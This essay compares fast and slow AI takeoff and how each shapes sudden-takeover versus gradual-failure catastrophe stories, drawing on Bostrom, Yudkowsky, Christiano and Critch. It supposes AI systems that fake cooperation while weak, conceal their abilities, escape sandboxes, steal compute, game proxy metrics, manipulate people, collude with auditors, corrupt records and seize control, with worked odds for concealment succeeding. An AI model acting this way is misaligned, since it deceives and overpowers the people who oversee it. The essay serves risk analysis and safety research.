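# Takeoff speed and the choice between sudden-takeover and gradual-failure stories of AI risk

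## Takeoff speed, jumps in capability and the two kinds of failure story

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some writers, such as the research group AI Impacts, instead define it as AI's passage from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Takeoff speed is how quickly this change happens, measured in capability, economic output or technological progress. Researchers who worry about AI catastrophe have argued over takeoff speed for years. It affects how much time people would have to notice and correct a fault, and many of these researchers also thought it determined what a catastrophe would look like.

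### Two ways to lose control

In a sudden-takeover story, a laboratory trains a single AI system that looks like a modest improvement on the last one but is far more capable than its makers realise. The system is also misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals they did not intend. It behaves well while they can still switch it off. Once it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all the others, it seizes control in an episode that may last hours or weeks. The day before the takeover begins, the world looks more or less normal. The economist Robin Hanson, who rejects an early version of this story, summarised it in *Foom Debate, Again* as one in which a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement becomes able to take over the world in something like a weekend.

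In gradual-failure stories, humans lose control step by step rather than in a sudden takeover, and it might be hard to say when it happened. Companies, armies and governments hand work to AI systems because the systems do it better or more cheaply than people, and each handover looks sensible on its own. But the systems pursue something slightly different from what people wanted, such as fewer recorded complaints instead of fewer harms. After some years, so much depends on them that nobody can switch them off without wrecking the economy, and few people still understand enough to try. *What failure looks like*, by Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, is the best-known account.

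### What "fast" and "slow" run together

People usually sort these futures into "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff". These labels have caused much confusion because people use them to describe whether capability jumps, how long the transition takes, and whether one project or many are in the lead.

A jump, or discontinuity, is an advance far larger than the earlier trend would lead one to expect over the same period. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes a definition by the researcher Katja Grace, who measures the size of a jump in years of past progress. If scores on some test had been rising by two points a year and a new system gained forty points at once, that would be a twenty-year jump. Continuous takeoff is growth without such a jump, roughly following the past trend.

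Drawing that line takes judgement. Progress was much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the eighteenth century without foreseeing the industrial revolution would have badly underestimated progress in the nineteenth. Two people can therefore agree on every data point and still disagree about whether an advance was a jump.

Progress can also become extremely steep without a jump. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a series that models the arguments about advanced AI, separates jumps from an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research until progress is close to vertical. According to its summary, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects both an explosion and a jump that doesn't depend on self-improvement. Christiano expects the explosion without the jump, and Hanson expects neither. So Yudkowsky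 and Christiano both expect growth to end up extraordinarily fast, though readers often take them for opposites. They disagree about whether progress will jump above the trend on the way there.

The word "slow" misleads most about calendar time. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the LessWrong forum writer Raemon reports having long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took longer. Many people who use the term mean only that progress is smooth, and Raemon weakly expects smooth progress to take less calendar time on average, because AI would start contributing to AI research earlier. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares smooth progress to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away but skiing down would still be a terrible idea.

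The Davidson in the title is Tom Davidson, who wrote a report on takeoff for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. He estimated that this would take about three years, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year. People had been calling this kind of forecast slow.

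A world is unipolar if one AI system or project dominates, and multipolar if many have comparable power. Fast growth need not leave one project far ahead, because all projects could accelerate at the same rate. Hanson, for example, has argued that AI could make the world economy double every few months, but he doubts that any one project would outstrip the rest of the world.

Two answers to each question give eight combinations, and it is not hard to imagine a future that fits each one. In the table, "short" means months or less and "long" means decades.

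| Jump? | Passage | At the front | A future that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Short | One | A last insight carries one system far past every rival (close to Yudkowsky's view) |
| Yes | Short | Many | The same insight leaks at once, and every large laboratory uses it |
| Yes | Long | One | One project leaps to human level, guards its method and then finds further gains hard |
| Yes | Long | Many | The method behind the leap spreads, and everyone finds further gains hard |
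| No | Short | One | Research speeds up smoothly inside one project whose costs no rival can meet |
| No | Short | Many | The whole economy accelerates, with no project far ahead (close to Hanson's view) |
| No | Long | One | A single state-funded project absorbs most of the world's research and improves on trend |
| No | Long | Many | AI spreads through the economy much as electricity did |

The combinations are possible but not equally likely. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats a jump as strong evidence for a single leader, at least at first, since one project will presumably make it before the others. Speed affects the number of leaders only indirectly in that model, and other factors affect it too. High fixed costs keep competitors out even when progress is continuous, while AI systems that can easily trade code and knowledge would help laggards catch up.

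### Two yardsticks for speed

The most widely used definition of slow takeoff comes from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins, and fast otherwise. If the four years didn't have to end first, every takeoff would count as slow, because any year in which output doubles also falls within a four-year interval in which it at least doubles.

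At 3% a year, the growth rate Christiano used for the present, output doubles in about 23 years. Reaching the four-year doubling threshold requires growth of about 19% a year, and reaching the one-year threshold requires 100%.

Suppose the growth rate doubles every year: 3%, 6%, 12%, 24%, 48%, 96%, 192%. Output rises by a factor of about 2.2 over the four years from 6% to 48%, before it has doubled in any single year. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, although the world goes from ordinary growth to nearly doubling its output annually within about five years. If growth instead stays at 3% and then goes to 30% and 300% in successive years, output rises by only 42% in the four years before the 300% year, so the takeoff is fast.

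Christiano's test concerns the run-up to superintelligence because he held that the real disagreement was about that period, not the one after it. In a later debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) revisited the passages where he had argued this. If somewhat weaker AI is already very useful, output should reflect that before the strongest systems arrive. The test also allows for what *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls "no takeoff", in which output never doubles within a year.

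An older definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), measures how long it takes to get from a roughly human-level system to one vastly more intelligent than all of present humanity combined. In AI Impacts' list of his categories, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. Bostrom was interested in what people could do in the time available. Over decades, governments can react and engineers can test each system before building a stronger one, but hours are too short for either.

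The two definitions can classify the same future differently. If fairly capable AI spreads through the economy and doubles world output in four years, and one laboratory then builds a human-level system that becomes superintelligent in two days, the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, which is based on output. It is fast by Bostrom's, which is based on the time from human level to superintelligence. The classifications are reversed if AI takes thirty years to go from human level to superintelligence while the law keeps it out of most work, and output then doubles within a year of the law changing.

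This second kind of mismatch can arise without any change in the law of growth. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an economy in which the part driven by AI grows faster than everything else but starts out so small that it barely affects total output until it is almost transformative. This can happen at growth rates that look ordinary for a young industry. If the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year and the AI part triples every year, the four-year doubling still comes first. If the AI part quadruples every year, it doesn't, so the takeoff fails Christiano's test and counts as fast, even though AI's contribution has followed a steady exponential without any jump in capability.

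Yudkowsky's scenario, in which growth stays near 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies, is another awkward case for the output test. Output never doubles within four years, so the takeoff isn't slow by this test, but an economist watching output would have seen nothing unusual beforehand.

Neither measure is obviously the right one, and other writers have suggested replacements. Tobias Baumann proposed tracking how quickly autonomous AI systems gain a larger share of economic activity, if necessary in "political time", which adjusts for how fast society is changing. Others would rather compare the length of takeoff with the work needed to align the systems. That comparison is probably closest to what people worried about catastrophe want to know, but it is much harder to measure. In practice, "fast takeoff" is still used strictly for a takeoff that fails Christiano's test and loosely for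 any transition to superintelligence within days to months.

### The claim that takeoff speed decides between the stories

The dispute goes back to late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question in a long series of blog posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published them as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", which he called "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a passage in which he estimated that it would take weeks or hours. Hanson replied with evidence from the history of economic growth. He counted only three comparable accelerations (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) and found that the gains had spread more equally with each one.

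Much of the later argument treats the shape of growth as a crux, meaning a question whose answer, if it changed, would change a person's conclusion. For example, if someone would cancel a picnic only because of rain, the weather is their crux.

According to this thesis, people who expect a jump in AI capability will expect a sudden takeover, and people who expect continuous growth will expect a gradual failure. If capability jumps, no comparable system can hold back the first one past the jump, and its makers have no experience with anything almost as strong. It may therefore get a decisive strategic advantage before they understand what they have built. If capability grows continuously, slightly weaker systems came before it and rivals own comparable ones. People have probably also seen warning shots, which are small or medium accidents that reveal a danger before it is catastrophic. No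 single system can then beat everyone else, so if humans lose control, they must lose it to many systems over a longer time.

Stated this way, the thesis is about jumps, although people usually phrase it in terms of speed. It also depends on several steps, each of which could fail separately. A project might pull far ahead without any jump if its costs shut out competitors. Many systems of comparable power might suddenly act together. If the shape of growth is a crux, people who change their minds about it should also change their minds about which catastrophe to expect. Someone who stopped expecting jumps but still expected a sudden takeover would be a counterexample, unless another of their beliefs had also changed.

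## Why sudden takeover was thought to need a jump in capability

In the classic sudden-takeover story, from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's writings, a project crosses a threshold beyond which its AI improves very quickly. The project leaves its rivals behind, its developers get no usable warning, and the AI takes over starting with almost no resources, perhaps a few servers and an internet connection. Some of these steps depend on a jump in capability much more than others.

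### How the story goes

*Superintelligence 8*, part of Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book, divides his scenario into four phases. Researchers first build a "seed AI", a system that can help improve itself. Eventually it does most of that work, and its intelligence explodes. It then prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and, if necessary, escaping human control. Finally, it carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition.

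Bostrom names six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. The AI doesn't need all six to begin with, since a system good enough at AI research could give itself the others.

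In a 2021 debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano), Yudkowsky sketched a more concrete version. A company runs an AI on a dozen internal experiments, where it tentatively helps build smaller AIs. The company then sets the next generation to work on itself. This produces a much better AI designer, so the excited researchers give it ten times as much computing power. Its successor works out that it has to hide its abilities from humans. It secretly builds a version of itself elsewhere on the internet and steals processors for its experiments until it becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky warned readers that his view did not depend on this one scenario.

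### Crossing the threshold

*Superintelligence 6*, an earlier instalment of the reading group, gives the equation behind Bostrom's threshold:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The threshold, called the "crossover", is the point at which the system itself begins to supply most of that effort.

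In a very simple version, outside researchers supply a constant effort E, the system supplies an effort aI in proportion to its intelligence I, and recalcitrance R never changes. Then

dI/dt = (E + aI) / R

While aI is small compared with E, intelligence rises by about the same amount each month. Once aI is much larger than E, intelligence doubles every (R ln 2)/a months. Growth speeds up smoothly between the two, and when aI equals E, the system is improving only twice as fast as the outside researchers could improve it alone.

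So the story needs a short doubling time after the crossover, but not a jump at the crossover itself. Bostrom thought a short doubling time was likely, because human-level AI would attract interest and investment while recalcitrance probably stayed level or fell. He had already suggested in an earlier essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that the passage from human level to superintelligence might take "days rather than years".

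Yudkowsky compared the threshold to the point at which a nuclear pile becomes critical. The pile's multiplication factor is the size of each generation of neutrons divided by the size of the one before. Over 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons shrinks about 22,000-fold if the factor is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001. Christiano had argued that AI mediocre at self-improvement would come before AI great at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought the gap might be only a month, or an hour.

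The pile shows that a smooth change in a machine can have abrupt results, but not that AI is near such a point, and Grace doubted Bostrom's case for this. Her example was a version of Google search that finds things 10% faster. If Google's own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that weak takes a very long time to matter. An AI project would have to produce most of its own inputs before feedback became the main source of its progress, and few organisations come close to doing that.

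Bostrom also gave reasons to expect a real jump around human level. The last missing insight might arrive when everything else was ready, or a machine that had just learned to read well might rapidly absorb the whole internet. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why such a machine wouldn't already have read most of the internet on the way to human level. Developers have since trained language models in much this way, on huge amounts of online text, while the models were still far weaker than people. The easy gains from reading came early, so they can't also supply a jump around human level.

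### Leaving rivals behind

Crossing a threshold helps one project win only if the others don't cross it at nearly the same time. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014) reports Bostrom's estimate that leading projects in some historical cases were a few months to a few years ahead. Whether such a lead is enough depends on how much capability grows during it.

Suppose that capability doubles every T months, so that after t months the leader has capability

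C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/T)

A rival on the same path, L months behind, has the capability that the leader had L months ago, C(t − L). Dividing one by the other gives

leader's advantage = C(t) / C(t − L) = 2^(L/T)

The leader's advantage is 2 raised to the number of doublings that fit into its lead. If capability doubles once a year, a six-month lead makes the leader 2^(6/12), or about 1.4, times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every three months, the same lead makes it 4 times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times. A very large advantage can therefore arise under steady exponential growth.

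By this arithmetic, a project can outrun its rivals without a jump if growth is fast enough. A jump would have the same effect at ordinary growth rates. If the leader's capability suddenly rises 64-fold while every project's capability otherwise doubles once a year, the leader has made a six-year jump in Grace's sense. It will then be about 90 times as capable as a rival six months behind, until that rival makes the jump too. Grace remarked that extremely fast progress affects the gap between projects in much the same way as an abrupt jump.

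The formula assumes that capability lies on a single scale. A leader might be 64 times better at designing chips but no better at persuading generals, or its rival might be ahead in the one skill that decides the contest. The formula also assumes that the leader keeps its technology to itself. A rival who steals a working copy of the leader's system erases the lead, whether it was 64-fold or 1.4-fold. Companies also sell access to what they build, because a technology usually earns more when more people use it. As Grace pointed out, copies of a single AI program might together be far more capable than humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because different people would control them.

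A more serious objection is that the formula holds the lead at six months while everything else speeds up. If all research runs twelve times faster, a lead of the same length is twelve times harder to gain. Suppose a project keeps 50 useful ideas to itself. Those ideas are worth a six-month lead if the field produces 100 a year, but only a half-month lead if it produces 1,200. A six-month lead with annual doubling and a half-month lead with monthly doubling both give an advantage of 2^0.5, or about 1.4, so the extra speed doesn't increase the leader's advantage.

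The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued that one project could win even in a smooth takeoff, later decided that he had made this mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he compares two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The formula describes this case, which fits projects that rely entirely on their own discoveries. He then supposes that the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research, which is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The lead, measured in time, now shrinks dramatically.

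One reader replied that leaks and spying depend on people, so they may not speed up as much as research does, and a project could then accumulate far more ideas before anyone stole them. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would help enough. So high speed magnifies a lead that a project already has, provided that the project does most of its own research, but it doesn't reliably create a lead the way a jump does. This is probably why sudden takeover seemed so much more plausible with a jump than without one.

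### Getting no warning

The makers of a powerful AI would presumably test it, so a sudden-takeover story needs a reason why the tests don't stop them from going ahead. Bostrom's explanation is the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves cooperatively while it is weak, and increasingly so as it gets smarter, then strikes without warning or provocation once it is strong enough.

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, describes how people might come to trust such a system. In his scenario, a driverless truck crashes into traffic and a military drone fires at civilians. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, and everyone concludes from the data that smarter AI is safer. A team then tests a general AI in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and lets it out because its behaviour improves as its intelligence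 increases. The data were accurate but came from systems too weak for the pattern to reverse.

The system stops cooperating because its incentives change. As *Treacherous Turn* explains, an agent that can't yet take what it wants by force does better by cooperating and trading. An agent whose operators can still shut it down or change its goals also has reason to appear friendly. Both reasons disappear when the agent becomes strong enough to take what it wants and resist its operators.

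A system's behaviour can change abruptly even if its ability grows smoothly. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 0.9. It does better by attacking only if its chance of success is above 90%, so it cooperates just as fully at 89% as at 10%, but attacks at 91%. An observer tracking its behaviour as its ability grew would see no change until it attacked.

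Yudkowsky made the same point about concealment. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators will come before one that can hide all of it. But the first system won't try anything, to avoid getting caught. The AI that is very certain of hiding everything will attack, so people who look for a slightly weaker AI making a slightly weaker attack won't find one.

His 95% is a share of meaning, but the argument is easier to check with probabilities. Suppose a takeover needs 100 separate acts and fails if the operators notice any of them. If each act has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, the plan has a 0.6% chance of succeeding. That rises to 37% at 99% per act, and to 90% at 99.9%. A system that acted only when its odds were better than even would therefore stay quiet at 99% per act but go ahead at 99.9%.

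An AI could turn against people suddenly without a jump in capability, or even fast progress. One whose abilities grew over thirty years could still turn in an afternoon, and Bostrom's own example begins with systems that improve gradually over years and decades. The AI doesn't always have to be scheming, either. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For years, it can do this only by giving good answers and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better.

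Smooth growth should still make some warnings more likely, because there would be many intermediate systems, built by different people, and some would probably overestimate their chances and attack too early. Yudkowsky answered that the early signs would look like good news. A weak AI that partly understands its situation would avoid doing things its operators would notice and dislike, and they would be pleased that it had learned what not to do. If they did recognise the danger, he expected them to stop and try to align the system, but to fail while somebody else pressed ahead. This last prediction rests on how hard alignment is and how badly people coordinate, so it would hold even if the warning were perfectly clear.

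The treacherous turn is a good explanation of why one system might give no warning, but a much weaker reason to think that no earlier system would give one. Speed also matters, because a warning is useful only if there is time to act on it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that in a slow takeoff researchers would know far better than in a fast one what kind of system they had to make safe. They also thought that wider public concern could lead to perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before.

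A takeover might also come without economic warning signs. Yudkowsky expected the decisive system to be a research prototype, far ahead of anything on sale. He also expected regulation to keep capable AI from changing much in the meantime. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if the remaining delay is bureaucratic. This part of the story needs takeoff to be quick compared with the time it takes to bring a product to market, but it doesn't need a jump in capability. If bringing a product to market takes two years, a six-month takeoff could be over before its effects reached the market.

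### Winning from almost nothing

A treacherous turn is a catastrophe only if the attack succeeds, and that depends as much on the AI's starting position as on its ability. The weaker its position, the more capable it has to be. An AI confined to a laboratory has to acquire money, machines and allies while the people who already have them try to stop it, whereas one that already runs factories, power grids and communication networks can begin by refusing to give up control of them.

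The trade-off can be put into rough numbers. Suppose that power is resources multiplied by capability, and that everyone else unites against a project with a share s of the world's resources. The project matches them when its advantage in capability, m, satisfies

m × s = 1 − s, so m = (1 − s)/s

The table combines this with the lead-time formula, assuming everyone else's systems are as good as the project's were L months earlier.

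| Share of the world's resources | Advantage needed | Lead needed if capability doubles every year | Lead needed if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,999 times | 13.3 years | 13.3 months |
| 1% | 99 times | 6.6 years | 6.6 months |
| 10% | 9 times | 3.2 years | 3.2 months |
| 50% | None | None | None |

At roughly today's pace of progress, a small project would need a lead of more than a decade (first row). Almost nobody in a competitive field has such a lead, so the sudden-takeover story requires a jump in capability or extremely fast growth. With a six-month lead, the project's capability would have to double about every two weeks.

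Christiano reached a similar number in a guest section of Grace's post, estimating that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He considered this conceivable but unlikely. A reader objected that the team might only need to overpower the world's armies, not outproduce its whole economy, and that an AI could steal what it hadn't made. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, so a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to succeed in robbing everyone else.

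These calculations assume that the larger side wins, and history gives some reason to doubt that. Joshua Fox, another reader of Grace's post, pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each brought down a large empire with a few hundred men. Others answered that European diseases had greatly weakened the empires and that many local rebels had joined the Spaniards. Kokotajlo replied years later that an AI could have that kind of help too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge.

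This is a fair point against the table, since hacking and manipulation can turn few resources into many. But the Spaniards' opponents had never met anything like them. Christiano allowed that a sophisticated AI might do well in all-out conflict against a completely unprepared world, though he would have been surprised if the world were still so unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. He therefore thought the question still depended on whether a rapid and unexpected jump was possible.

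### Why people who rejected the jump dropped the story

By 2014, according to Grace, few people believed that a single AI project would get to dictate the future. Doubters often rejected an earlier claim in Bostrom's argument, such as that one project could plausibly become more capable than the whole world in less than a month. Without that claim, an AI could still make a treacherous turn, but it would no longer be much stronger than everything around it.

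Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrased the reasoning of people who took this view, many of whom cited Christiano. They argued that jumps in technology are very rare, and that one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. They therefore expected AI to develop more like the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread among many projects that trade with and steal from each other. Coalitions of slightly weaker projects would hold the leader back.

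In his guest section, Christiano wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through a single country or coalition. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else together, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size. Anyone who expects AI to give a small group control of the world therefore has to explain why AI would be different. The main difference he found in Bostrom's account was the possibility of an abrupt rise in productivity. Without such rapid changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as an exception.

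This reasoning does not rule out explosive growth, which Christiano himself expected. He could still reject the classic story because he thought weaker AI would already have spread through the economy by then. A laboratory's rivals would also be growing explosively, and the world would no longer be unprepared.

His argument is also much weaker for anyone who starts with a large share of the world's resources. In a passage Kokotajlo quotes in his review, Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less and less time as progress accelerated.

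## How gradual failure works without a jump

If no project can outgrow the rest of the world, a catastrophe has to happen some other way. Christiano described one in March 2019 in *What failure looks like*. In his account, companies and governments deploy AI widely and capability never jumps. Things go wrong because researchers have not solved "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. He wrote that failure would probably not look like the stereotype of a powerful, malicious system that takes its creators by surprise. His story has two parts, which end very differently.

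### Part I: getting what people can measure

Trial and error is a powerful way to reach a goal if someone can measure the result soon afterwards. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep the ones that work. But no such measurement shows which advice best helps Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, so the helper has to understand the question. Similarly, a fall in reported crime is easier to measure than a fall in actual crime, and someone's wealth on paper is easier to measure than their real control over resources.

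Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Machine learning strengthens this bias because it is trial and error on an enormous scale. Human deliberation about the future doesn't improve nearly as fast, so it has less and less effect on where society goes.

People will try to direct this power with proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about. A police force might train its systems to reduce complaints and make citizens report feeling safer. At first, these measures improve because policing improves. Eventually, the easiest way to improve them further is to hide failures, suppress complaints and manipulate citizens. Similarly, investors who own shares in ever more profitable companies try to spend the money on changing the world, but their AI advisers only manipulate them into thinking they have.

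For a while, people notice these faults and fix them with better proxies or bans. But as the economy gets more complicated, finding a better proxy becomes too hard for unaided humans, so they give that job to AI too, again with a measurable target. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, but that AI could take over that work too.

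There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really are getting richer, and the AI systems' behavior resembles ordinary corporate lobbying. A state that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Humans end up with little influence over the future, even though no AI ever attacked them. Later writers developed this outcome under the name "gradual disempowerment".

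Gradual failure requires time for AI to spread, but not a jump in capabilities. Christiano wrote that with a fast enough takeoff, he would expect something closer to the stereotype of a sudden takeover, because broad deployment becomes less likely as AI progress speeds up. He thought the basic problems would stay the same but occur inside one laboratory.

### Part II: systems that want influence

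Part II adds systems with goals of their own. Training tries out a huge number of policies, or ways of behaving, and keeps those that score well. Some of these policies may seek influence. An influence-seeking policy that understands its situation will also score well, because scoring well gets it deployed and trusted. The score therefore can't distinguish it from a policy that only aims to do the job.

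Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals give a system reason to seek influence, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes policies little by little, so it might arrive at roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to work. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thought it possible, but less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

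Influence-seeking systems would be hard to remove. If operators give more power to whichever systems seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain power. Inspectors can catch an influence-seeking system only if they have knowledge it lacks. Once AI systems reason better than people, the inspectors have to be AI systems too, and they are subject to the same training pressures.

Up to this point, the change is gradual. The systems make money for their owners and offer sensible policy advice. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. People understand the danger in general terms, but they can't tell how large it is, and prevention is expensive. If they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for prevention.

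Society comes to depend on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover from a "correlated automation failure", Christiano's term for many systems failing together. The systems then have more to gain from controlling what is left after a breakdown than from continuing to cooperate. The story ends abruptly when a war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes a few of them go wrong. The resulting disturbance pushes others into situations unlike their training, and they go wrong too.

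A slow rise in dependence can produce this kind of sudden collapse, much as in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. Suppose each failing system causes r others to fail on average. As long as r is below 1, a single failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) failures, including the first. That is 2 when r is 0.5 and 20 when r is 0.95, but there is no such limit once r reaches 1. Companies that connect their systems more closely might raise r only slightly each year, and accidents would stay fairly small until r was close to 1.

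In Christiano's story, the loss is permanent because the surviving systems try to keep their influence and are too sophisticated to remove. If the machines had merely broken, engineers could eventually restart them. He also described a quieter version, in which military leaders give an order and find that the automated army ignores it. They panic and try to respond, but they depend on the same machines to do so.

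In the comments under *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo questioned the abrupt step. He argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should want to police each other. He added that we may already be unable to recover if every world leader launched a coup at once, but that doesn't make such coups likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that simultaneous coups could happen without much coordination, as when many military commanders seized power for themselves in China's Warlord Era. Dai also suggested that AI systems might expect humans to take their influence back unless the systems acted first.

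Ngo thought the outcome depended on whether enough systems could act together while others opposed them. This seemed difficult to him if each had about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Part II has a gap here, because a takeover by many comparable systems needs some reason for them to move at the same time, while a single system far ahead of everyone doesn't need to coordinate. Christiano's shock provides a signal, but it doesn't guarantee that enough systems will act on it.

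### Two later versions

Christiano returned to the subject in April 2021 with *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he described as a story where alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently and the outcome is worse than he expected. In the story, AI runs factories, finances new ones and designs the drones that defend them. Its work becomes too complicated for people to evaluate directly, so they judge it by its results.

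Developers learn from early accidents not to trust the first result they see. For example, an AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. Developers respond sensibly by penalising a system whenever a fraud comes to light later, installing many more cameras, and adding auditors to check the existing ones. The systems then learn to make sure that nothing looks wrong in later checks, as well as in the first one.

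These fixes work for a long time, but they all rely on problems eventually showing up in some record. The systems later become able to control every record. They corrupt or physically destroy the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data with good news forever. They also stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The story therefore ends in a violent takeover, even though the systems are still trying to make things look good, as their developers trained them to do.

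A reader asked why an inspector AI wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan. Christiano answered that if an AI could explain the danger in terms people understood, people would already have trained AIs to do so. The story therefore assumes a plan that doesn't look clearly bad to humans even after someone has pointed out all the catches. He said this was one way the story was more pessimistic than his usual view.

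Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had published a similar story a week earlier in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his "Production Web", companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't begin to fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other until they can operate without outside input. They switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. They also sell people so many cheap goods that nobody can show in court that consumers were harmed. By the time everyone agrees there is a problem, the factories are well defended and people's basic needs depend on them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water or oxygen that humans need to survive.

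Critch then retold the story with the details changed. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom. The ending stays the same because competition to produce more pushes the world back towards automation, whoever takes each step. He compared this to a group walking to a restaurant, who keep going if one of them wanders off. He concluded that fixing or shutting down one company's AI might not help much, and that people should also try to reduce the competitive pressure.

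Critch's stories put much more weight on competition than Christiano's do. One reply under Critch's post asked where the harm comes from, since a company with aligned AI could automate just as fully, join the same trading network and still use its resources as its shareholders wish. Competition explains why companies automate, but it explains why they do so dangerously only if the safe way costs more, or if they can leave others to bear damage such as the loss of drinking water.

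Critch also wrote a fast version, the "flash economy", in which organisations run entirely by software have deals with almost every major company by day 150. In the second year, these organisations begin to cover the Earth with factories. Critch argued that processes of this kind can arise at any speed, though he conceded that a slow war gives people more chances to make peace.

### Seven stories compared

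In September 2021, Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin sorted seven AI takeover stories by whether capability jumps, how many systems take over and how those systems are misaligned. Misalignment is outer when the training objective fails to capture what people want, and inner when the system learns a goal other than that objective. The table gives their classification, and its last column summarizes why, in their account, people don't stop the takeover.

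| Story | Jump? | Systems | Misalignment | Why people don't stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box (the classic sudden takeover) | Yes | One | Outer or inner | They have no time |
| Flash economy | Yes | Many | Outer | They have little time, and the benefits are large |
| *What failure looks like*, Part I | No | Many | Outer | The harm is ambiguous |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | No | Many | Outer | They rely on patches, which work for years |
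| Production Web | No | Many | Outer, more severe | Competition outweighs visible harm |
| *What failure looks like*, Part II | No | Many | Inner | Competition outweighs repeated failures |
| Kokotajlo's smooth takeoff with one winner | No | One | Outer or inner | One project pulls ahead in a race |

Takeover tends to come sooner when the systems' goals are worse. In Part I, the systems have to keep the world looking good by many rich measures, which takes great sophistication. Clarke and Martin thought there was perhaps an even chance that some humans would be left alone in that scenario. The Production Web companies only have to keep producing. In Part II, the systems only have to keep humans from taking back control, so they can take over earlier and with less ability.

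The flash economy scenario includes a jump but still ends with many AI systems, because the breakthrough spreads before anyone can monopolise it. Researchers surveyed that year spread their probabilities across both fast and slow stories rather than simply choosing one.

### Replacing speed with pressure

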